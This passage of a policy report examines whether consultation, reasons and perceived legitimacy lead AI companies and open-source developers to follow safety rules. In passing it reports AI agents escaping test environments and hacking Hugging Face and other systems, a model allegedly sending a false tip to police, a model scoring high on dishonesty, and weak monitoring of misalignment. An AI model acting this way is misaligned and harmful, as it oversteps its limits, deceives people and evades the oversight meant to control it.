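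OpenAI's spokesperson also complained that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This is an objection about consistency, one of Leventhal's elements of a fair procedure. It has some basis, because a few days earlier the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) had listed incidents involving other companies' agents, including one in which an Anthropic model allegedly sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. That suit, which three other advocacy groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. But a prosecutor has to start with some company, and the Hugging Face attack was the most serious known incident. Any defendant would make this argument if it could, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's executives think of the state's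 authority.

European regulators have moved more slowly but may treat companies more consistently. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU's law will have missed these accidents, as California's did for a different reason.

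### An outsider looks inside

Most of these cases depend on published documents or on one side's allegations. METR, the independent organisation that Benton joined, got a closer look at Anthropic. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

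METR also considered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could therefore compare disclosure with conduct directly, which Wang and colleagues couldn't do. Anthropic has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, partly for its transparency. The companies below it publish less, and they probably have undisclosed weaknesses too.

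METR's ability to report any of this counts in Anthropic's favour, since SB 53 doesn't require outside reviews. A company that allows them will look worse than one that doesn't, at least to readers who compare only the number of faults found.

### What else changed in 2026

The new laws have most clearly affected the documents companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies, including xAI and Meta, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing makes the laws the most likely reason. But anyone can see when a framework is missing, so a company that didn't publish one would almost certainly be caught, and fear of a penalty is enough to explain compliance with this requirement.

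It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks more faithfully now that the law requires it. xAI faced credible allegations of breaches before the law, and OpenAI faced them afterward. The larger number of allegations in 2026 does not show that binding rules made compliance worse, because watchdogs have more reason to look for breaches that may be illegal, and journalists have more reason to report them.

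A company loses no money by promising to pause above a certain level of danger while all its models are far below that level. But the models also changed, and by 2026 companies were rating their own in the highest categories of cyber risk, so keeping promises from 2023 and 2024 started to cost them significant money. In the notation of the deterrence account, *g* rose. Companies would probably have weakened some of their promises that year even if no legislature had acted and nobody's opinion of any regulator had changed.

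Public attention grew at the same time, especially after July, and companies may have taken some of their actions later in the year to protect their reputations. The federal government also intervened. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national security grounds within days of its release in June. A company that behaved more cautiously in the autumn of 2026 could have been responding to any of these.

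The European evidence is also hard to interpret. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the AI Safety Index despite being based in the region with the strictest law. But the Index stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines, so we can infer little from Mistral's grade about how companies behave when they can be fined for breaking the law.

The researchers in these studies didn't ask anyone at a company whether California or the EU was entitled to make the rules. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire covered whistleblowing, testing and internal use of models. Companies' statements to reporters are a poor substitute, because a company being sued has to sound respectful of the law whatever its executives think. To find out whether legitimacy played any part, researchers would have to ask executives and safety staff the same questions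 several times, as Murphy, Bradford and Jackson did with tax offenders, and compare the answers with outside evaluators' findings.

Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below the laws' thresholds, since these companies should otherwise be similar. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to follow its own framework only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. But only about a dozen companies had published frameworks by late 2025, and few of them have revenue close to that threshold.

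## Do reasons and consultation make AI companies accept a rule?

Lawmakers can try to earn a company's respect by asking for its views before writing a rule and giving their reasons afterwards. Researchers have tested both practices in experiments, mostly on students, employees and the general public. Most of these experiments measured acceptance, meaning whether people were content with a decision or with the way it was made. Acceptance is different from compliance, because a company may obey a rule that it resents, or secretly break a rule even after helping to write it.

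### Having a say

In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in which 179 students worked towards a target that an experimenter set. Some students had no say in the target, some gave their opinion before the experimenter set it, and the rest gave theirs afterwards, when it was too late to change it.

Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control over the target explained only part of the benefit of speaking, so people seem to value a hearing partly for its own sake.

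A regulator that only pretends to listen may not get the same result with a frontier company. These students barely knew the experimenter and had little at stake. A frontier company employs people to compare each draft of a rule with the last one, and they will notice if their comments never change anything.

### Giving reasons

*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined 54 samples from research on explanations. People given an explanation judged decisions fairer and responded more cooperatively, especially when the decision had gone against them. According to *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, PLANSPONSOR's trade-press report on the analysis, the main result was that employees retaliated about 43% less after an adequate explanation. The report adds that a poor explanation may be worse than none.

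The 43% figure measures retaliation, which included complaints, anger and stress as well as theft (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005, *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*), so it does not show a 43% fall in rule-breaking. Bobocel and Zdaniuk also note that field studies typically asked employees whether their employer had explained a decision adequately. Employees who already trust their boss will probably be easier to satisfy, so these studies may overstate the effect of explanations.

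Excuses worked better than justifications. In this research, someone who gives an excuse admits that a decision is bad for the other person but denies responsibility for it, as when an official tells a company, "The statute sets this deadline, and I can't move it." Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right, as when a legislator says that a month's delay is worthwhile because the model could help people attack hospitals.

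Lawmakers chose the rule, so they can't honestly blame anyone else for it. If they justify it instead, the company can dispute whether the goal is worth the cost. The agency that enforces the rule may have an easier time explaining the parts it had no power to change, because it can honestly say that the decision wasn't its own.

### Making decisions in the open

Lawmakers could go further and let people watch them decide. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, tested this with stories about decisions in a school. People were more willing to accept how representatives had made a decision if they learned the reasoning behind it. Meeting behind closed doors and explaining the decision carefully afterwards was usually enough. Full openness worked better only when it revealed a respectful and rational debate, which legislators can't always promise.

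In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues ran a similar experiment about regulators with 1,546 Dutch adults. A control group read only what an agency was for. The others also read that the agency had given an offender a second chance and later punished it. Some of them were also told how the agency had reached its decision, why, or both.

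Learning about the decisions increased people's trust in the education and health inspectorates but did not significantly affect their trust in the financial markets authority. Across all three agencies, it accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. Reasons had a distinct advantage over other information only for the education inspectorate. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to relate to a regulator in an abstract, technical field such as finance, and AI safety is at least as abstract.

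The effect of transparency may also depend on what is being decided. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that transparency is less effective for decisions that trade off human life or well-being against something else. Rules about catastrophic risk involve this kind of trade-off, since somebody has to decide how much risk of mass death is tolerable in return for faster progress.

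Whether people accept a decision usually depends more on whether they like the outcome than on any of these practices. Across 27 Swedish experiments, a favorable outcome increased people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as a change in procedure did. In some of these experiments, researchers gave school classes an average of $290 and varied how each class decided whether to donate the money or spend it on a party. Students who got the outcome they wanted also tended to rate the procedure as fairer.

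The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that the politicians had listened. A company that loses an argument over a safety rule may therefore sincerely complain that it wasn't properly consulted, even if the consultation was excellent.

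### Factories that commented on a rule

All these experiments tested individuals, and none of them checked whether anyone obeyed a rule. A trial in Vietnam did both jobs better. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, worked with a government-affiliated chamber of commerce that was collecting comments on a draft rule about hazardous chemicals in the workplace. J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam* describes how they randomly divided 1,200 firms into three groups:

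- One group received the draft, a summary and a video about the rule's goals and effects, and could comment on it in an interview. Three months later, these firms got a report on what had changed, with replies to some of the comments.
- Another group received the same information about the draft but no chance to comment.
- The comparison group watched a video about the chamber's consultation work in general.

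About a year later, the chamber offered every firm a visit from a chemical safety auditor. Firms given the chance to comment were 8–10% more likely to let the auditor onto the factory floor. If a refusal counts as non-compliance, they complied with 42% of the relevant clauses, compared with 36% in the comparison group. Firms that received only information did no better than the comparison group.

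The firms that received only information knew the rule's purpose and requirements, but that knowledge did not change their behavior. This suggests that explaining a rule well does not by itself increase compliance. It also makes it unlikely that the firms in the first group complied more simply because they understood the rule better.

Being invited to comment seems to have mattered more than the comments firms made, as it did for the students who gave their opinions too late. Only 28% of the firms made a comment clear and substantial enough to have changed anything, and the effect was larger when Malesky and Taussig left those firms out. So the firms probably weren't rewarding the government for adopting their suggestions either.

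The compliance figures should be discounted somewhat, however, because refusals to be audited count as non-compliance. If consultation persuaded 9% more firms to allow an audit but changed nothing inside the factories, measured compliance would still rise from 36% to about 39%, which is half of the reported gap. Malesky and Taussig calculate that firms in the first group did comply more, provided that firms that refused an audit were at most half as likely to be compliant as firms that allowed one. That assumption is plausible, but nobody inspected the factories that refused.

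The evidence on legitimacy is also indirect. The researchers asked firms whether regulators knew enough about the industry to do their job. The share that said yes rose by 24 percentage points in the consulted group and by 17 points in the others. The question measures only one part of perceived legitimacy, because a manager can think officials are competent without thinking they have a right to give orders.

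Consultation can also reduce compliance. *The danger of not listening to firms* (Malesky and Taussig, 2017), a separate study of Vietnamese firms, found that firms that helped design a rule were more likely to comply with it only if they thought the government had responded to their input. Firms that took part and saw no response were less likely to comply than firms that had never taken part. This may be because firms that dislike the government tend both to break its rules and to accuse it of not listening. But if being ignored does make firms less likely to comply, the many regulators that invite comments and never answer them would do better not to invite them.

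Frontier AI companies are very different from these factories. Most Vietnamese firms had little access to the people who wrote the rules, and an invitation to comment was new to them. In 2016, 61% of small and medium-sized private firms thought policy favoured large, well-connected ones. OpenAI and Google meet legislators often, so one more meeting is unlikely to change their view of the state.

### Two Californian bills

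Lawmakers have consulted AI companies to very different degrees, although nobody has randomly assigned companies to be consulted. California tried twice in two years to regulate the same companies.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. That July, Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. In August, legislators dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

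OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. This is an objection about legitimacy because it concerns who is entitled to decide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone was using them for something risky.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him on what to do instead. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and finished it in June. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around their recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before he signed it, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI opposed it.

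SB 53 had a more careful procedure than SB 1047 and won more acceptance, but it was also much cheaper to comply with because it had no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. The Swedish experiments suggest that the lower cost mattered more than the procedure. Amodei's view of SB 1047 also improved after legislators made changes his company had asked for, so the company had influence over the outcome as well as a voice in the process.

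### Signing the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI probably had the widest consultation of any AI rule. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, and around a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others took part. The experts published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not.

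OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, though Google warned that the EU's rules could slow down AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and called the copyright chapter over-reach.

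xAI's choice is revealing because all three chapters came out of the same process. Different experts led the work on each, but the Commission appointed them all, and they consulted in much the same way. If xAI had rejected the code because of how the EU made it, it should have rejected the safety chapter too. It looks more like a company that accepted the part it could live with.

Meta's complaint that officials exceeded their legal powers is harder to interpret. This is a classic objection to legitimacy, and it could be right. But Meta had the same chance to comment as the companies that signed, so not having a say can't easily explain why it was the only large American developer to refuse the whole code.

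### An order with no time for comments

In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic far less opportunity to make its case. Within days of Fable 5's release, the government restricted foreign access to the company's newest models on national security grounds. Anthropic complied by withdrawing the models for everyone.

In the survey of environmental managers by Rorie and her colleagues, belief in a duty to obey the law mattered only when it came to ignoring a direct order from a regulator. Anthropic had received such an order, but anyone with an Anthropic account could check whether the models were still available, so the company would certainly have been caught disobeying. Fear of a penalty is enough to explain why it obeyed. Anthropic also withdrew the models from Americans, which the order didn't require, perhaps because the company couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign.

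The table keeps what companies said about each rule apart from what they did.

| Rule | Consultation | Main reason given | Acceptance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Legislative hearings, and amendments that Anthropic had sought | Preventing catastrophic harm | Anthropic gave cautious support; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | None to observe, because of the veto |
| SB 53 | Public comments on an expert report, then the legislature | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI opposed it, then asked for a stronger version | Companies published frameworks, but a watchdog accuses OpenAI of breaches |
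| EU code | Around a thousand participants and three drafts | Helping companies meet the AI Act | Most large Western developers signed; xAI signed one chapter and Meta none | Too early to judge |
| June 2026 order | Little or no time for any | National security | Obedience alone doesn't reveal it | Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone |

Anthropic complied most visibly with the rule that had the least consultation. This shows that a company can comply without having had much say in a rule. It doesn't show that consultation is useless, because the order was also the easiest rule to enforce.

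### Objecting without disobeying

Companies that reject a rule have mostly fought it by lawful means. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against SB 1047, and Meta declined to sign the European code. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it was unconstitutional. A company that sues disputes one authority's right to make a rule, but it also asks another authority, the court, to settle the question.

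None of these companies announced that it would break a binding safety rule because the rule was illegitimate. Even Meta, which had refused the code, published a fuller safety framework as the American and European deadlines approached.

Accepting a rule hasn't reliably led companies to follow it either. xAI signed the safety chapter of the European code in the summer of 2025. Within weeks, it released a coding model that scored well above the dishonesty limit in the company's own new safety framework. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but kept its more ambitious promises out of the document that is enforceable under that law.

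OpenAI is the only company here that both opposed a rule and later faced serious allegations of breaking it. But the allegations concern promises that OpenAI wrote itself. The company also says it complied with the law, which would be unusual for someone defying an authority on principle.

Plenty of defiance could be happening quietly. A company that doesn't respect a rule has good reason not to say so while breaking it. It would more likely interpret its duties narrowly or avoid looking for problems it would have to report, and outsiders would rarely find out.

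### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI's reversal on SB 53 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what makes a company accept a rule. Lawmakers had finished consulting on the law by September 2025, and OpenAI opposed it anyway. Eleven months later, the company asked California to strengthen it. The procedure that produced the law hadn't changed, so procedure alone can't explain the reversal.

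The obvious explanation is the break-in at Hugging Face a month earlier. According to Constantin, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, as its own were when they escaped, and to require developers to monitor such models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which is close to what had happened at Hugging Face.

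The incident might have influenced OpenAI's executives in several ways. They may have learned that the danger was real and so come to agree with the content of the rule. Or they may have been thinking of the company's reputation and its competitors' costs. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, so a wider law would have covered them too. OpenAI could have had any of these motives without changing its opinion of California's right to regulate it.

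The process may still have helped. Eight months under the law may have shown OpenAI that California would apply it reasonably, making it less risky to ask for more. But the company's request was narrow, and disputes about OpenAI's own compliance continued through the autumn.

### Are complaints about legitimacy just bargaining?

A sceptic would say that companies object to a rule-maker's authority when they dislike the rule, and drop the objection when they have enough to gain from accepting it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a more careful version of this argument. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguishes two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. It can avoid the law, for example by redesigning its technology so that the law no longer applies, or it can try to change the law. Companies usually try to change laws by lobbying, but Yew and Judge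 argue that technical safety work can serve the same purpose.

Yew and Judge's examples include companies' comments about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI described evaluation practices as "nascent" and suggested that governments concentrate on developing them. Yew and Judge think such arguments steer regulators away from binding requirements and towards voluntary standards, with the industry as the technical authority. On privacy, Google told the EU that prioritising privacy-enhancing technologies would make it hard to comply with parts of the draft AI Act on datasets.

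Yew and Judge don't claim that companies are insincere or that their safety techniques don't work. This is sensible, because an argument can be both convenient and true. The science of evaluations was immature in 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI still had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods.

A better test for bargaining is what makes a company drop its objection. A company that sincerely thinks only Congress should regulate frontier AI should object to every state law, including mild ones and ones that hurt its competitors. By this test, OpenAI's behaviour suggests bargaining. It argued for federal rules in 2024 but asked a state to extend its law in 2026, although it may have decided that Congress would never act. xAI's partial signature also suggests bargaining.

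But the sceptical reading explains only companies' public statements, which come from lawyers and lobbyists whose job is to bargain. The engineers who run safety tests may have quite different opinions of the same rule, which could affect how carefully they carry it out.

### When consultation weakens the rule

If companies mainly want rules that cost less to follow, consultation gives them a chance to get them. Malesky and Taussig note that when businesses participate in rulemaking in Vietnam, it is normally large, well-connected firms using back-room influence. Their trial avoided this by inviting a broad sample of firms, many of them small. An AI regulator can't easily do the same, because only a few companies develop frontier models and they all have good lobbyists. In 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had privileged access to the people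 drafting the European code, including their own workshops.

Companies know things that regulators need to know, so the changes they ask for aren't necessarily bad. If a company shows that a required test measures nothing useful, dropping the test saves money without reducing safety. It is more worrying when companies persuade lawmakers to remove the body that would have checked on them, as happened with the state agency in SB 1047. That change saved little work for companies that intended to comply, but it made violations harder to detect.

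If lawmakers keep making concessions, they will eventually arrive at a rule that everybody accepts. Compliance will also be high, because the rule will require little that companies weren't already doing. In the deterrence account, *g* will have fallen to nearly zero, and we couldn't learn from a survey of satisfied companies whether *d* had risen.

Zalnieriute (2023), in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, makes the more radical criticism that fair-looking procedures can entrench the power of AI companies because people care so much about procedure. One example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions about what users may post but not the company's business model. She also cites 26 studies of European and American privacy laws, none of which found that the laws had meaningfully improved people's privacy. Companies had responded to the laws with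 checklists, training and new job titles.

Her preferred remedies include breaking up AI companies, taxing them, and turning them into public utilities. Her warning about paperwork doesn't depend on accepting those remedies. A law that only made companies publish a safety framework would resemble the American privacy rules that Zalnieriute describes, under which a company could avoid liability by posting a privacy policy. SB 53 is stronger because it also requires companies to follow what they publish, though that may make little difference if nobody checks.

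### Visible authors, familiar reasons and a second look

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) is more optimistic about procedure and proposes three principles for designing rules. Integration means that institutions the public already recognises as authoritative should make the rules, so that everyone can see who wrote them. Familiarity means giving reasons in a form that the people affected find credible. Contestation means that people can challenge a decision, get an impartial review and receive a remedy if the decision was wrong.

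Abiri mainly asks whether the public will accept the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, and doesn't test whether the principles make companies obey. But the principles apply readily to a company subject to a safety rule. Meta complained that the European code's drafters had gone beyond what the legislature enacted, which was in effect a complaint about authorship. A code that cited the article of the AI Act behind each requirement, and explained why the requirement followed from it, would at least narrow that objection.

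Familiarity is harder to achieve because a safety rule has more than one audience. Engineers want to know which test to run and why 10^26 operations is the right threshold, while the public wants to know who is protecting them and from what. An explanation that satisfies one group may confuse or annoy the other, so a regulator would probably have to write a separate one for each.

Contestation may be the most useful of the three, because it could settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a release. Companies could ask the state what a framework requires and get a binding ruling within about ten days, with a right of appeal. They would get a real hearing but would not control the result.

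It would also provide evidence about acceptance and compliance that researchers now lack. Any company would welcome a favourable ruling, so researchers could learn much more from unfavourable ones if outside evaluators later checked whether the company's staff had followed them in work the regulator couldn't see.

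## Why do researchers and open-source developers follow or ignore safety limits?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Those who build on these models include students, hobbyists, academics and small companies, many of them unpaid. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen models alone. No regulator could inspect them all. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that regulators can't verify open-source developers' self-declared compliance with the EU's AI Act, and that developers outside Europe can ignore the law without meaningful consequences.

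For most of these people *p*, the chance of punishment, is close to zero. If they follow a burdensome rule, their reason must lie in *d*, which includes perceived legitimacy and peer norms. A hobbyist also has no chief executive or lawyer to overrule them, so the person who forms a view of the rule also decides whether to follow it. This makes the open-source community the clearest test of Tyler's theory in AI.

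The effect of perceived legitimacy on compliance is hardest to test among researchers and open-source developers. Nobody has a list of them to sample from, and someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record that an outsider can check. Many developers may also break rules without knowing that the rules apply to them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models and code alongside their papers may be liable under the Act, although lawmakers meant to exempt research.

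### Whom researchers trust

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026), the newest and smallest of the surveys, reports the views of 15 practitioners, who considered the AI Act highly relevant to their work. Asked what worried them about failing to comply, 80% chose legal and liability risks, 67% damage to their reputation and 53% commercial consequences. These answers fit the deterrence account, but because the question was about the risks of non-compliance, respondents had little chance to express a sense of duty.

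In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed people who had recently published AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses, mostly from universities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source.

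So these researchers accept responsibility in principle but distrust the companies that would write many of the rules. When asked for their greatest worry about AI, about 11% named malicious use, the most common answer, and only 3% named existential risk, so they would probably find a rule against helping criminals more reasonable than one meant to prevent losing control of a superintelligence. The survey came two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and opinions may have changed since.

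Researchers can also want a precaution without wanting the government to impose it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 AI researchers and a sample of the public on AI systems that might have experiences of their own. On a scale from −2 to 2, researchers' average support for developers adopting safeguards now was 0.79. Their average support for governments passing regulation now was −0.09, compared with 0.81 among the public. The gap between researchers' two averages is what one would expect if they agreed with the content of a rule but doubted the authority behind it. However, the topic is unusual, and the two questions differ in more than who acts.

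*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers about whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A strong majority also wanted machine-learning institutions to review research before publication.

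### The missing study

None of these surveys connects researchers' opinions with their conduct. No published study seems to have measured both perceived legitimacy and compliance among AI developers, so the question in this report's title has no direct answer.

Researchers' survey answers may reveal little about what their employers do. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 43% of researchers working in industry said that AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators have given explicit permission. Many of them presumably work for companies that don't ask for permission, though they may have no say in the matter.

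A direct study would be fairly easy to run on a platform like Hugging Face, where anyone can see whether a developer has documented a model. The platform could randomly divide developers with undocumented models into three groups. The first would get a plain request for documentation, the second would get the same request with reasons, and the third would comment on the proposed template and receive a reply before getting the request. Researchers would count how many developers in each group completed the documentation and ask all three groups whether the platform had a right to request it. This would be much like the Vietnamese trial on chemical safety, where some factories refused to let an auditor in, but researchers could check the documentation without needing permission.

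### Statements of impact

If trust produces compliance, researchers should be most willing to follow rules made by scientific organisations. Academic conferences have tested this informally. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement about their work's broader impact, including possible harms. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and authors who thought the requirement didn't apply to them could say so in the statement.

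Most authors wrote something, but when Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues studied 300 of the statements, they found that some described specific consequences while others stayed vague. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from all the accepted papers, concluded that such requirements need better incentives and clearer guidance. NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and added a question about harmful impacts to a checklist. ICML, another leading conference, later began to require impact statements, but its 2024 template included a stock sentence that authors could use, saying that none of their work's possible consequences needed highlighting.

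Respect for the conference could explain why authors wrote a statement, but so could the small effort involved and the worry that a reviewer might still mark them down for leaving it out. These motives weren't enough to make all of them think hard about harm. Authors can easily satisfy a rule that asks for reflection without reflecting, and a conference with thousands of submissions can't readily tell which statements are sincere.

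### Licences that forbid harm

Developers also make rules for each other. From around 2020, some began releasing models under licences that prohibit harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or creating malware. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had use restrictions, and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. An earlier study put the share with use restrictions above 20%, so that share may have fallen, if the two studies counted in the same way.

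Some developers do want such limits. McDuff and colleagues put a tool online for writing use-restricted licences, and people created over 300 such licences in 14 months with little publicity. But developers who want to restrict how others use their work may not accept other developers' restrictions.

Licences that restrict how a model may be used commonly require anyone who builds on the model to pass the restrictions on to the next user. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether developers accept these restrictions. They traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each project's licence with the model's.

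| Licence on the model | What it mainly asks | Projects that kept a licence of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Credit the author | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Share modified versions on the same terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | Don't use it commercially | 6.7% |
| Share-alike, a weaker copyleft | Share modifications, though often not the software around them | 1.7% |
| Use-restricted | Don't use it for listed harms, and pass the terms on | 0.4% |

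The open-source movement invented copyleft, and its supporters care about it a great deal. If developers followed copyleft more often than AI companies' restrictions because they saw it as more legitimate, that would fit Tyler's theory. The table supports this only weakly. About 6% of the project licences in the study were copyleft anyway, so some developers would have chosen one whatever the model's terms. Copyleft is also much older and better known than the companies' restrictions, which could also explain why developers follow it more often.

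For the 0.4% figure, Jewitt and colleagues measured whether projects passed the licence terms on, not whether developers used the models for harm. A developer who forgot to pass them on may never have done anything the licence forbids. The result also depends on which terms count. Under their own rules, 35.5% of the links between models and projects broke the model's licence, compared with only 3.2% under a set of rules from the European Commission's licensing tool, which wasn't designed for restrictions on use.

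Developers also neglect much lighter requirements. Permissive licences typically require people to include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, and only seven had both. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. These companies have plenty of lawyers and don't object to permissive licensing, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than defiance. Carelessness probably also explains much of the neglect of use restrictions.

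Hardly anyone enforces these licences. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) found that no model's creator had sued for penalties or an injunction over a breach of such terms, although some had suspended users' accounts. This may be partly because courts might not uphold the terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that these are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for such licences, warned that enforcement would fall on developers, who are often volunteers with few resources. Breaches are also hard to detect. Software can find a model's name in a project's code, but it can't easily tell whether someone is using the project to deceive people.

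Defenders of these licences can reply that enforcement in court was never the main purpose. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes the licences as better suited to establishing norms than to binding anyone. Establishing norms is a reasonable aim, but a norm works only if people notice it, and the GitHub results suggest that most developers don't read as far as the prohibited uses.

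Some of the largest developers have stopped relying on use restrictions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibited certain uses of its earlier open models, but Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new generation would have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4* describes the change as a response to long-standing criticism from developers. DeepSeek, whose V2 and V3 models had use restrictions, now releases most of its weights under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Dropping a restriction that nobody enforces may do little harm, because it doesn't stop criminals and careful companies have to pay for legal advice to follow it.

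### Cards that developers leave blank

Safety documentation takes more work than a licence notice, and its readers are mostly strangers. Hugging Face lets developers add a "card" to each model, a page describing how they trained it, what it is for and where it fails. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected the platform's public records in September 2026 and found that 66% of about three million models had a card. An earlier study of some 32,000 cards found that fewer than half of the models had one.

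Having a card doesn't require much, because the count includes cards that are almost empty. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues review smaller studies of what the cards contain. One scored 100 model cards against the AI Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems and found that they usually included technical details but mostly lacked safety information. Another found that under 7% of the cards for 11,682 popular datasets had a section on bias and limitations.

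Developers may be more likely to write cards when they have an audience or when the platform requires it. In one study, 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded, though this may be because people prefer documented datasets. On Hugging Face, 99.5% of demonstration apps have a card, because an app won't run without one. The platform gets almost complete compliance without fining developers or appealing to their conscience, but it can't make them write anything useful on the card.

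Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,394 (0.033%) of about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and apps on the platform mentioned the AI Act. Most of these had a sentence or two claiming compliance or passing responsibility to whoever uses the model. Only nine argued that the Act didn't apply, and one of these relied on a threshold that comes from non-binding guidelines rather than from the Act.

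The 0.033% figure isn't a compliance rate, because developers can follow a law without naming it, and the Act exempts most free open-source models from all but two of its documentation duties for general-purpose models. The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired both models partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. Developers who don't mention the Act may be unaware of it, indifferent to it, or correct in believing that it requires little of them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that individual developers often lack the legal expertise to work out what they have to do.

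Developers also do little to police each other, and enforcing European law is not yet a norm among them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions in which users accused someone of violating the Act. One user started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

### Holding a model back

Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, so safety limits are most effective when applied before release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

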